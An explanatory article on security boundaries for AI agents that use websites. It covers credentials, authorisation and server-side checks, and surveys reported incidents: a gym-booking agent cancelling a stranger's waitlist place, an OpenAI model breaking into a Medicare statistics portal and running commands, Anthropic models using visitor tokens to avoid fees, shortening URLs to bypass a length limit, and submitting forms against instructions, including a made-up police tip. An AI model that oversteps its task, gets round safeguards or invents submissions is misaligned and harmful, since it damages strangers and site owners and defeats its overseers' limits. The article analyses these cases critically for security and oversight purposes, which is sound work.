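# Security boundaries for AI agents that use websites and other ordinary software

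## How does an AI agent use a website, and what limits what it can do there?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by choosing actions in software, receiving the results and choosing again. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about a gym's timetable, an agent can open the gym's website and book a class. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the help page for its Chrome browser agent, lists typical tasks: restaurant reservations, travel bookings, online shopping and fetching receipts. Agents do nearly all of this on websites that other people own and built for human visitors.

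An agent's task scope is the set of actions that the user's request can reasonably cover. The website's owner also permits some actions and not others. An agent overreaches when it goes outside either limit. Security boundaries should prevent this, and they are built into the agent's permissions, the program that runs it, the step where a person approves its actions, and the website itself. Website owners have had to defend their sites against badly behaved visitors for decades, but many do it poorly. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), has advised the owners of online services to plan for agents that find and exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale".

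### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent produces only text, so a program around it has to turn that text into actions, such as clicks, and return the results to the model. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe this as a perception-action loop in *Whose Agent Are You?*, a study of how to tell web agents apart by the traces they leave. The model starts from the user's instruction, observes the current state of the software, reasons about the next step and selects an action. It then uses the outcome to help choose its next action.

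Anthropic's developer documentation *Computer use tool* describes how the company's Claude models can operate a desktop. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a list of seventeen tools, including ones for taking a screenshot, clicking at a position and typing text. The model replies with one or more tool calls, which are short structured messages that each name one action and its details. For the request "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop", a reply partway through might contain a left click at pixel position 512, 742, followed by a request for a screenshot. The program performs the click, takes the screenshot and sends both results back. The model then uses the new screenshot to decide what to do next. The loop ends when the model replies without any tool calls or the program reaches a preset number of rounds.

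A single reply from the model can contain several actions, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which the program runs in order until one fails. Several steps can therefore be finished before the model receives another screenshot. Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm important actions to put the check before each action rather than each reply. It also warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without checking.

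All the information the model gets about a website during a task comes from these results. If the server replies that a booking succeeded, the loop continues on that basis, whether or not the server should have allowed the booking.

The results also contain text that strangers wrote, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, someone places text in a page, message or file that makes an agent follow their instructions instead of its user's. In one of Google's examples, a hidden instruction leads the agent to copy private information from the user's email and post it on a public website. An agent can also go beyond its task when there is no hostile text on the page.

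Because the program rather than the model carries out the actions, the developer can choose where they happen. Anthropic tells developers to use a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Its sample version of the program runs in a container, an isolated environment within a computer's operating system.

### Screenshots, page code and direct requests

When a person opens a page for booking a class, the browser fetches code from the website's server (the owner's computer, which holds the records) and draws the page from it. When the person presses "Book", the page's code sends the server a short request containing the class's number and proof of who has logged in. The server changes its records and replies. Programs, including the site's own pages, send such requests through an interface called the site's API. An agent can work with the drawn page,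 the code behind it, or the requests themselves.

Agents of the first kind work from pictures. The program takes a screenshot, the model picks a position on it, and the program moves the mouse there and clicks. Kang and colleagues put the computer-use agents from Anthropic and Google in this group, along with OpenAI's Operator and the open-source system Skyvern. Such an agent receives roughly what a human visitor sees, so if a button is further down the page, the agent has to scroll before it can select it.

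Other agents read the page's code. Browser Use, an open-source framework, parses the HTML, the language that describes a page's text and structure, and uses it to prompt the model for the next action. AutoGen, another framework, uses the accessibility tree, a condensed description of the page's buttons, links, headings and text boxes. Code is often easier for a model to process than a picture, but it can include content that is off screen or that the page hides from people, so hiding a button from human visitors doesn't necessarily hide it from an agent. Kang and colleagues built a test page with a button that appears only while the mouse hovers over a certain panel. The page shows whether an agent finds the button by moving the mouse or goes to it straight from the HTML.

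The third way is to skip the page and send requests straight to the API. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) compared browsing with using the API on tasks such as counting the commits (saved changes) that one user had made to a software project. On that task, the browsing agent had no answer after 15 steps, while the agent with access to the API needed three lines of code. Browsing agents have improved a great deal since 2024, but one API request can still replace a long string of page loads and clicks, so the API is often the quicker way to complete a task.

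An agent may be able to use more than one of these methods. Anthropic's introductory example for its screenshot-and-click tool also gives the model a command line, which the company says Claude typically uses alongside the tool. A model with a command line and a network connection can write its own requests, whatever the page looks like. Some products block this. OpenAI, for instance, prevents the agent in its Atlas browser from running code in the browser.

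### How an agent comes to act as its user

A server identifies users only by their credentials. A credential is a password, key, token or session cookie that lets its holder act with an account's permissions. The server therefore treats an agent that holds a user's credential as that user.

An AI agent most often gets access to a user's account through a session where the user has already logged in. After someone logs in, the server gives the browser a session cookie, a string of characters that the browser attaches to every later request so that the person doesn't have to log in again. The technology site Notebookcheck pointed out in an article on OpenAI's cloud browser that this cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. An agent working in a logged-in browser can therefore use the account without either. Google says its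 Chrome agent has access to the same sites as the user, including those where the user is signed in.

If no session exists yet, the user can log in to create one for the agent. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT agent pauses at a login and asks the user to take control of its virtual browser. It captures no screenshots while the user types, then resumes the task, and the cookies persist for later sessions. The newer ChatGPT Work runs its browser in the cloud. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a sign-in form that passes the user's credentials directly to that browser without showing them to the model. Users who don't want the agent to act under their accounts can choose OpenAI's logged-out mode, in which the agent uses none of the existing cookies.

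The second route is to use a stored password. The crude version is to write the username and password into the agent's instructions. Anthropic's documentation explains how to do this and warns that logging in raises the risk of bad outcomes from prompt injection. In Google's more careful version, Chrome's password manager signs the agent in to a site with the user's permission, without sharing the password with the agent.

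Keeping the password away from the model prevents the model from leaking it. It does not limit what the agent can do after login, because the session has the account's full powers.

Delegated tokens are the third route, and they can give the agent narrower access. Under OAuth, the usual standard, the user logs in at the service itself and consents, and the service then issues an access token to the agent's program. *Application Security Engineering*, a course text from The Engineering Codex, explains that this lets the program act on the user's behalf without handling the password. A service can issue tokens that cover only some actions, such as reading a calendar but not changing it. But the service has to have built support for tokens, and a small business with a booking page often hasn't, so the agent has to use the session or the password instead.

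Security engineers can judge all three routes by least privilege, the principle that a program or person should hold only the permissions needed for the job. A logged-in session fits this principle poorly. An agent sent to book one class may also be able to cancel the membership or change the home address, because the account allows it.

### What the page shows and what the server enforces

A website uses a credential for authentication, which means checking who is making a request. It must separately decide whether that person or program may do what the request asks, which is called authorisation. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for developers, stresses that a logged-in user is often not authorised to perform every action that is technically possible in a system. A visitor who has not logged in may still be authorised to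 do some things, such as load the login page.

The same distinction applies to agents. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that an agent may hold a valid token but lack the authority for a particular request. They argue that each tool call should be authorized when it is made, because a broad credential issued at the start of a task cannot settle which later actions are allowed.

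A website can enforce its limits in the page or on the server. The page can leave out a button, make a date unclickable or reject a form that contains too large a number. The server can check each request when it arrives and refuse any that break a rule. Both kinds of limit look the same to a human visitor, but the page runs on the visitor's own machine, which can send the server any request its owner likes. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, covers servers that rely on the visitor's machine to apply protections meant for the server. Anyone who alters the page's code, or sends requests without it, bypasses those protections. OWASP therefore tells developers never to let a check on the visitor's machine decide who gets access.

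Limits enforced by the page are still useful. According to MITRE, they show honest users what counts as valid input, and they help detect intrusions, because input that the page should have blocked suggests that someone bypassed it. The first use matters a good deal for agents, because the page is often where the rule appears in readable form. An agent that sends its requests directly to the server may bypass the limit without seeing the rule.

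The most damaging gap is the missing authorisation check, where a server carries out a request without checking that the requester is entitled to make it. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose web address for a list of transactions contains the account number. Without the check, a customer who changes the number could see a stranger's transactions. The server has to check, on every request, that the user is allowed to see that particular record, even if account numbers are hard to guess. Developers forget this often enough that OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks broken access control, the category that includes this flaw, first.

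### Four requests to one booking system

At a hypothetical fitness studio, members may book places up to seven days ahead and cancel their own places at any time. The booking page has a calendar in which later dates are grey and do not respond to clicks, and it shows a "Cancel" button only beside the member's own bookings.

The server behind this page is careless. When a request arrives, it checks the session cookie, so it knows which member has logged in, and it checks that the class or booking exists and, for a new booking, that the class has room. Then it carries out the request. It never compares the date with the seven-day window. It never compares the name on a booking with the member who is cancelling it. (Both gaps existed in the software of a real Australian gym, where an agent used them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*.)

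A member asks an agent to book them into the Tuesday evening class every week from this week until June. The agent works in the member's logged-in session. It books this Tuesday and then the Tuesdays for months ahead. It cancels the member's place in a yoga class this week because the times clash. One of the later Tuesdays is full, so the agent cancels a stranger's place to make room.

| Request | Did the user ask for it? | Should the account cover it? | Do the site's rules allow it? | Does the server accept it? |
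|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book this Tuesday | Yes | Yes, the place is in the member's name | Yes | Yes |
| Book months ahead | Yes | Yes as to whose place it is, but not for those dates | No, the window is seven days | Yes |
| Cancel the member's own yoga place | No | Yes, the booking is the member's | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel a stranger's place | No | No, the booking is someone else's | No | Yes |

Booking this Tuesday is fine, but booking months ahead puts the member's request in conflict with the studio's rule. The member did ask for this, but they can't waive the rule by asking an agent, or a friend, to ignore it. Whose booking it is and how far ahead anyone may book are separate checks, and a server can have one without the other. OWASP's *A01:2021* (2021) also lists record ownership and business limits separately.

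The yoga cancellation is the debatable action. The studio's rules allow it, and some members would be glad that the agent had resolved the clash. But a member who had meant to choose between the two classes would not be, and might lose the yoga place to someone else before noticing. The errand did not mention cancelling anything, so it is safer to assume that the agent should have asked.

Cancelling the stranger's place fails on every count except the last. The agent needs no special skill to do this, because it has just cancelled one booking and the request to cancel another has the same form. An agent limited to screenshots and clicks would have had trouble cancelling the stranger's place or selecting the distant Tuesdays, since no "Cancel" button appears beside other people's bookings and the grey dates can't be clicked. An agent that writes its own requests doesn't face either obstacle.

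The final column of the table is the same in every row. A flaw lets the server accept requests that the rules forbid, so an agent with a valid login can overstep those rules without stealing a password or breaking into anything. The agent receives four confirmations and no warning, because the confirmation for the stranger's place looks like the one for this Tuesday.

Surapani and colleagues connect failures like this with the confused deputy problem, an old idea in computer security, in which a go-between uses its own powers to do something for a person who had no right to have it done. Here, the studio's server can delete any booking in its records, and it used that power for a member who had no right to the deletion. Agents add more go-betweens. The user who sets the task, the model that chooses the action, the program that holds the credential and the server that receives the request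 may all be separate parties, and each can act as if one of the others had checked that the action was allowed.

According to OWASP's guidance, honest mistakes can sometimes get round an access check, but fully realising the threat typically takes malicious intent. That is a fair assumption for human visitors. Most people press the buttons on the page and never find out what else the server would accept, so a site with careless access checks can run for years without trouble. But nobody in the booking errand was malicious, since the member wanted an exercise class and the agent was trying to get one.

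If the studio repaired its server, the distant bookings and the stranger's cancellation would fail, and the agent would receive an error message. The yoga cancellation would still go through, because the studio has no rule against it and its server receives the agent's requests but not the member's instructions. Preventing it requires a control on the user's side, where those instructions are known.

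## What have agents done when given ordinary tasks?

Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported the real gym case in August 2026. In September the Australian government disclosed that an OpenAI model had broken into a Medicare statistics website while looking up spending on skin medicines. In October Anthropic published cases from its own tests and internal work. Nobody had asked the agents in these cases to attack anything.

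### The gym booking

The ABC identified the user only as Andrew. He works for an Australian company that sells AI products to other businesses. He had been experimenting with OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's open-source program that connects an AI model to email, calendars, websites and payment services so that it can carry out tasks. Andrew's copy used Anthropic's Claude. He wanted a place in one of his gym's popular morning classes but considered booking "a chore", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, so he gave the job to the agent.

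An AI agent asked to book a gym class reported within minutes that it had found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym permitted, according to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot And Removes User*. Press accounts differ on whether it went on to book them. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* describes an offer to book the later dates, whereas IBTimes UK reported that the agent had already secured them. If it did book them, it broke the gym's rule before telling its user, instead of leaving the user to decide whether to do so.

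Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent sent the booking system a request to cancel the place of the person at the top of the list, and the system cancelled it. "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1," the agent wrote, adding that Andrew had already moved from fourth to third. It explained that the API didn't check whether users were authorised to cancel other people's reservations.

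To answer Andrew's question, the agent tested a cancellation on a stranger's place in a live system. It could have answered without touching anyone's place, for example by telling him that cancellations looked unprotected and that it hadn't tried one.

When Andrew asked the agent to put the person back, it said it couldn't because of how the system authorised API calls. The booking system apparently had some check on adding people to a waitlist that it didn't apply to removing them. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back, behind Andrew. The agent apologised and promised to leave other people's places alone. Andrew then had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

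The agent's messages show only that one person lost their place on a waitlist and everyone behind them moved up by one. Some coverage exaggerates the damage. IBTimes UK wrote that Andrew took first place in the queue, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent removed someone from the class itself.

Almost all of the evidence comes from Andrew and his agent's messages. NDTV reported that the company behind the booking software told the ABC it did not discuss specific security matters, and nobody has publicly identified the person who lost the place. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, does not independently confirm the account. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and assessment, and the entry is based on press articles about the same account.

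People have also been suspicious because Andrew sells AI products. Information Age quotes the most popular comment in a Reddit thread on the case, whose writer took his claims "with a huge grain of salt" for that reason. A story about a startlingly capable agent could help his business, but the reports give neither his surname nor his employer's name, which would make it a poor advertisement. The flaw is also of a very common type. The account is plausible, but no outsider has verified it.

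The reports also did not specify which version of Claude was responsible, as Steinberger pointed out to Information Age. He said that the latest models from the leading companies would "usually reject" such behaviour, and that the same thing could happen with any program of this kind, not just OpenClaw. Without the version, nobody can rerun the errand to see whether a current model would do the same.

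### A question about skin medicines

The evidence for the Medicare case is much stronger because OpenAI, which ran the agent, has admitted to it. In an apology dated 28 September 2026, *How we will do better for Australia*, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites in June "in ways they were not authorised to".

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that administers it, runs a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which was a sensible place for an agent to look for a statistic. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) describes the site as a public service from which anyone, including researchers and journalists, can download health-programme figures anonymously.

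According to OpenAI's statement, most of which the trade site IT-Online reproduced, the company trains its models to find and analyse public information by giving them research questions on many subjects, similar to those that users might ask. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria, and the model had trouble finding the answer. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the Medicare portal had clear obstacles and that the agent had looked for a way round them, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reported that Albanese dated the access to 18 June.

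The model then got into non-public parts of the service. It examined technical information about the system and the service's source code, which OpenAI says it did to find the figure it was originally looking for. OpenAI says it also ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. In its review, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

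Running commands on a server is a much deeper intrusion than reading a page that should have been private. A visitor can normally send only the requests that the server was built to answer, but someone who can run commands may also be able to do other things, such as open files that the site never publishes. The credentials are another concern because they might give access to other systems. However, Albanese said the evidence available in September showed no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

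Albanese called the incident unacceptable. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles agreed but described the impact as "relatively minor", because the data consisted of aggregated medical statistics, and said that the system had not "been in any way compromised". OpenAI did not publicly confirm Albanese's claim that the model had written files to an internal server until a few days later, in a statement quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. Marles's description of the data is still consistent with what OpenAI has reported, but his claim that the system was not compromised is hard to reconcile with an outside program running commands and writing files on it. OpenAI had little reason to overstate its own model's intrusion.

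### Three other Australian agencies

OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation activity after a separate incident at the AI platform Hugging Face. In the same review, it found activity at three more Australian agencies, but those cases are less clear.

A model looking for public crime statistics used the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research's Crime Mapping Tool. The tool gives visitors' browsers the credentials they need to request data from its API. The model sent requests through the tool and received the application's configuration, website metadata, and records of operational jobs and logs, but no individual's crime records. The server was probably giving out more than the bureau intended, since people studying a crime map don't need operational logs. OpenAI's account doesn't describe the model defeating any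 restriction to get this data.

OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key for the Victorian Agency for Health Information's reporting system and used it to retrieve aggregate survey statistics and details of how the reports were set up. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, and that the answer depends on the agency's policies. Some website owners deliberately put a limited key in a page so the page can load its data, while others leave a secret key there by mistake. An agent that finds a working key can't always tell which has happened.

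At the fourth agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents collected statistics through third-party browsing and download services and requested the data behind its charts directly. They also tried to bypass access controls, but failed. The material they downloaded appears to have been public. OpenAI decided that this case did not meet its threshold for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access", according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). That description fits the data the agents obtained but not their attempts to bypass access controls, which might succeed at a site with weaker controls.

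Smalley and Greig mention two similar events in the United States over the summer. OpenAI agents tried and failed to breach the Department of Education's website, and they copied publicly accessible data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without authorisation from their trainers.

### Anthropic's October cases

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, disclosed a wider range of cases. The company withheld most of the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Several of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

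The most serious intrusion in the collection, which Search Engine Journal summarised, involved a university's public analysis tool. During an evaluation, the model Claude Mythos Preview received an error from the tool. It then found a script on the university's server that would return any file requested, and used it to read the script's own code. The code contained a flaw that let the model run commands on the server, and the model used this unauthorised access to finish calculations that the university offered to the public.

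In two other cases, Claude Mythos 5 accessed data without paying the required fee. During an evaluation, it took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. The other case arose in an Anthropic researcher's own work, where the model queried a state agency's database with a token that the agency's public dashboard gave every visitor.

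Several models, including Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, also bypassed a restriction that Anthropic had imposed. Some of Claude's tools for fetching web pages limit the length of addresses, which helps block injection attacks and other unwanted actions. The models got around the limit with free URL shorteners, which provide a short address that leads to a longer one. No website owner had forbidden this, but it defeated a deliberate safeguard.

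The remaining cases involved forms. An unreleased research model was given a practice copy of a government form, but it submitted the real one after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. People make this mistake too. Some websites show a summary after the last button and others send the form immediately, and an agent may not know which will happen until it clicks.

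Haiku 4.5 also sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, Anthropic had asked the model to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. On 18 July it worked on a page about the murder that had a form for tips. It wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street mentioned on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

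Search Engine Journal reported that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that Claude seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though the company said its view might change with further analysis. The tip ended up in spam and never reached the police department's Real-Time Crime Center. The police still objected to an AI system presenting an invented sighting as if it came from a person who knew something about the killing. An investigator who believed the tip could have wasted time on it.

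### Flaws, tokens and forms

In the first three rows of the table, an agent exploited a flaw. The next four involve tokens or keys that the agent found on the site, and the three after that involve forms. The last two don't fit any of these groups.

| Case | Task | Obstacle | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | Book a class, then see about moving up a waitlist | Booking window and three people ahead | Cancelled a stranger's place through an unprotected API | User moved from fourth to third; stranger lost their place |
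| Medicare statistics | Find spending on skin medicines | Figure hard to find; portal blocked the agent | Gained non-public access, ran commands, wrote files | Model obtained internal files, credentials and aggregate data |
| University tool | Complete calculations | Tool returned an error | Exploited a flaw to run commands on the server | Model completed the calculations |
| Property map | Obtain property data | Fee | Used tokens from the map's settings file | Model reached the data without paying |
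| State dashboard | Obtain data for a researcher | Fee | Used a token that every visitor receives | Model queried the database without paying |
| New South Wales crime map | Research crime statistics | None reported | Sent API requests through the public tool | Server returned configuration and logs |
| Victorian health agency | Find health statistics | None reported | Used an exposed access key | Agents obtained aggregate statistics and report settings |
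| Real government form | Work on a practice copy | Copy failed to load or the model closed it | Submitted the real form | Website received an unintended form |
| Form with a stopping point | Stop before final submission | Expected confirmation page was missing | Submitted several times | Website received unintended forms |
| Police tip | Invent and perform example tasks | None reported | Submitted an invented sighting | Tip went to spam |
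| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Find statistics | Access controls | Tried to bypass the controls and used outside download services | Bypass failed; agents obtained apparently public data |
| URL shorteners | Fetch web pages | Anthropic's limit on address length | Shortened the addresses | Models got round the limit |

The agents clearly overstepped in these cases. OpenAI itself says that the Medicare access should not have happened. In the gym case, the agent ignored limits that the website showed to members, and no reasonable reading of those limits lets one member cancel another's place. In the university case, permission to use the public calculator didn't include permission to run commands on the computer behind it, even though the model was only trying to get a result that the calculator was there to provide.

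It is harder to judge an agent's use of a token that a website sends to every visitor. Unlike a stolen password, the token is given out freely, and the website's own page uses it to request data from the same server, which the owner has set up to answer. This suggests that anyone is allowed to have the data the token gives access to. But the owner may have provided the token only so that the page could draw a map, and holding a valid credential doesn't settle which requests the holder is allowed to make.

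In the two Mythos 5 cases, the owners let people view a map or dashboard for free but charged for the underlying data, which is good evidence that they didn't want it taken without payment. Anthropic also classes these cases as working around a restriction. The case against the agent is weaker for the New South Wales crime map, since OpenAI mentions no fee or refusal. For the Victorian health agency, the case depends on policies that OpenAI says it cannot settle. Going by OpenAI's own details, its general admission of unauthorised access to "Australian government websites" covers one definite break-in, two cases in which the agents may have seen more than they should have, and a failed attempt to get past the controls at a fourth agency.

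Technical authorisation was hardly relevant in the form cases. The Philadelphia police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems, and their public tip form accepts submissions from anyone, so even flawless access checks would not have stopped the agent from sending a false tip. Haiku 4.5 broke an explicit instruction when it submitted the form that it should have left unsent, but its instructions for the example tasks lacked a needed rule about submissions. Even so, the police put up the form for people with information about a murder, so an invented sighting falls outside what they permit.

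### Released products and internal tests

The gym case is the only one in which a member of the public used an agent for a personal errand, and the evidence for it is the weakest.

The Medicare model was an experimental one that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. The activity at the other three Australian agencies also took place during internal training and evaluation. Most of the Anthropic cases for which Search Engine Journal gives a setting occurred during evaluations, but the state dashboard case occurred during a researcher's everyday use of Mythos 5 inside Anthropic. As far as Anthropic knows, none of its cases involved customer data.

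Anthropic's customers can use Haiku 4.5, but it sent the police tip during an artificial exercise that few customers would assign, in which the agent made up tasks on random web pages and carried them out. The task can matter as much as the model, and a released model may behave differently in a strange test than in an ordinary product.

Because of these settings, the internal cases are a poor guide to what customers' agents do, but they still matter to website owners, who receive requests from both test agents and customers' agents. Services Australia, for example, had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's training. According to Search Engine Journal, the public web search benchmarks that developers use to compare models also run on the live internet by default.

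Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were among the models that worked around restrictions in the internal cases, so recent models can still overreach. But using a shortened address or a visitor's token is much milder than removing a stranger from a waitlist. Steinberger suggests that the latest models usually refuse, and that may be right for the more blatant action.

### Why the cases give no rate

The known cases are not enough to work out how often agents overstep when given ordinary tasks, because they provide neither a count of the oversteps nor a count of comparable tasks.

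The count of oversteps includes only those that somebody noticed. OpenAI found its June activity because a July incident prompted it to look back. Albanese said investigators would examine why the government's systems had missed the Medicare breach. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. Andrew found out about the cancellation only because his agent mentioned it. Anthropic expects to disclose more cases as it scans more transcripts, including those of its staff using Claude.

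Companies also decide which of their cases to publish. After several AI developers disclosed hacking incidents in the summer, Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that such disclosures were responsible but had also served as "highly effective hype marketing". The suspicion about Andrew's story can apply to the companies too. But they also have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's disclosure led a prime minister to rebuke it publicly. Nobody outside the companies can tell which of these pressures has had more influence on the published list.

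The number of comparable tasks is also missing. The 481 million transcripts in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* relate to the separate cybersecurity incidents. In those tests, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Four is the number of models, not attacks, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Dividing four by 481 million therefore doesn't measure how often an agent asked to make a booking cancels someone else's.

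The tasks are also unrepresentative. Anthropic says that many of its cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, which give a model more reason to look for a workaround. Tests with many such tasks will produce more overreach than routine tasks like booking restaurants, even with the same model.

A carefully built test would not solve the problem, because models behave differently in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. In the evaluations, the agents worked on long tasks and had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test.

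Hsu and Arnesen then tried to find out why. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was for had a large effect. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted the results in opposite directions. An agent's score may therefore depend more on its guess about what its examiners want than on its suspicion that it is being tested. On this evidence, applying a failure rate from such tests directly to real use would make those six models look worse than they are. The evidence doesn't show how to correct the rate for other models or for a program like OpenClaw on someone's home computer.

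The tests can still help people choose between models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better in the evaluation also tended to do better in real use.

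## How good are agents at finding flaws in websites?

An agent has plenty of chances to find flaws during ordinary work. It may read the page's code, the server's complete replies and its error messages, which few people look at. Any of these can contain a working key, an internal address or a stranger's booking number. The gym agent in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) reported a flaw that was in the API rather than on the visible page.

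OpenAI describes a similar discovery in a hacking test of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The testers intended the model to watch the traffic on a simulated network, find a fault in a server's encryption and use it to recover a password. Instead, the model detected a logging service sending system records over the same network, decoded the records and found the password in them. The testers had exposed these logs by accident.

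Agents can also try many variations easily. When a form rejects a date, a person might try one or two others and give up, but an agent can write a short script that tries fifty. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentCyberRange* that most agents in their hacking tests relied on two general-purpose tools, one that sends web requests and one that runs scripts. The strongest agent spent an average of 28 minutes on each web application.

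### Access rules and input handling

Some flaws are much easier to recognise than others. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) compares two flaws in an invoicing application that requires users to log in. The search page has an injection flaw, the standard example of a mistake in handling input. The server pastes the user's search text straight into a database command, so carefully written text can change the command. The invoice page lacks an authorisation check, so any user can open any account's invoices.

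The injection flaw would be a mistake in any application, so a security company can write one rule per programming language to detect it and build those rules into a scanner, a program that searches code for known kinds of mistakes. The invoice flaw is a mistake only because of what the application is for, and the same code would be correct in an office where everyone shares invoices.

Duarte and colleagues write the missing rule as permitted(u, r), which is true when user u may act on record r. Each application has its own version of this rule. According to *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), developers usually leave it undocumented or scatter it through the code, so a scanner has nothing to compare the code with.

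Duarte and colleagues tested scanners and agents on 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws in 25 open-source web applications. Two standard scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of them, although Semgrep alone produced 6,398 warnings. An AI agent given the source code and told to audit it found three. The same model found 19 when the researchers' program directed its work. The program first had agents map the routes, which are the addresses and types of request that an application answers. The model then took one route at a time, listed what the route should guarantee, and looked for a request that would break one of those guarantees.

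The undirected agent did badly mainly because it stopped early. It could take up to 200 turns but used 59 on average, although the applications had a median of 220 routes. In 24 of the 30 runs, it declared itself finished. The model could recognise many of the flaws once it was looking at the right code, but it rarely found that code by itself.

These scores may understate what current agents can do, since the researchers used MiniMax-2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), rather than one of the strongest models. But the agents also had the source code, which a website's visitors normally can't see. A stronger model checked the directed agent's reports of flaws against the code and confirmed only 51% of them.

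An agent on an errand can find an access-control flaw by accident, without any of this analysis. Exploiting an injection flaw takes text designed to alter the database command, which few errands call for, but an access-control flaw may need only an ordinary request, like the one that cancelled the stranger's place at the fitness studio. *The Agent in the Middle* (Yang and Hu, 2026) describes access-control attacks as requests that are valid in form but violate rules about ownership, role or workflow. An agent can send such a request while trying to finish its task, and discover the flaw only when the server accepts it. The Medicare and university cases took more skill, because the models ran commands on the servers.

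### How common broken access control is

The 2025 edition of OWASP's ranking puts broken access control first. OWASP says that on average 3.73% of the applications tested had one or more of the category's 40 weaknesses. The ranking is based on data from more than 2.8 million applications.

OWASP asked its contributors how many applications had at least one instance of each weakness, so the 3.73% average appears to be the rate for a typical weakness in the category. The share of applications with any access-control flaw could be considerably higher. The corresponding table in OWASP's *Broken Access Control* (2021) supports this reading, since it lists an average rate of 3.81% and a maximum of 55.97%.

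The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* quotes a much higher OWASP figure, that 100% of tested applications had broken access control. This figure may come from confusing testing for a flaw with finding it. In the 2021 edition, contributors had tested 94% of applications for broken access control, and the 100% may be the newer version of that number.

The 3.73% also depends on what testers can detect. OWASP acknowledges that its data are largely limited to what the industry can test automatically, and access rules are hard to test that way. Semgrep, which makes one of the scanners that missed all 30 flaws, is among the contributors. A small business that has never had a security test probably doesn't appear in the data.

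### Scores from 2024 to early 2026

Agents in early research often had a lot of help. Fang and colleagues reported in 2024 that agents could exploit publicly disclosed flaws, and Yang and Hu note that agents in such work started from descriptions of the flaws. Yang and Hu also cite research in which agents hacked live websites.

*CVE-Bench* (2025) is a standardized test with 40 targets. Each target is a copy of a real web application with a flaw from the US government's National Vulnerability Database that has a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Testers can describe the flaw to the agent or leave the agent to find it. In March 2025, agents succeeded on 7% to 12.5% of the targets, depending on the set-up, according to results collected in *CyberEvolver* (2026).

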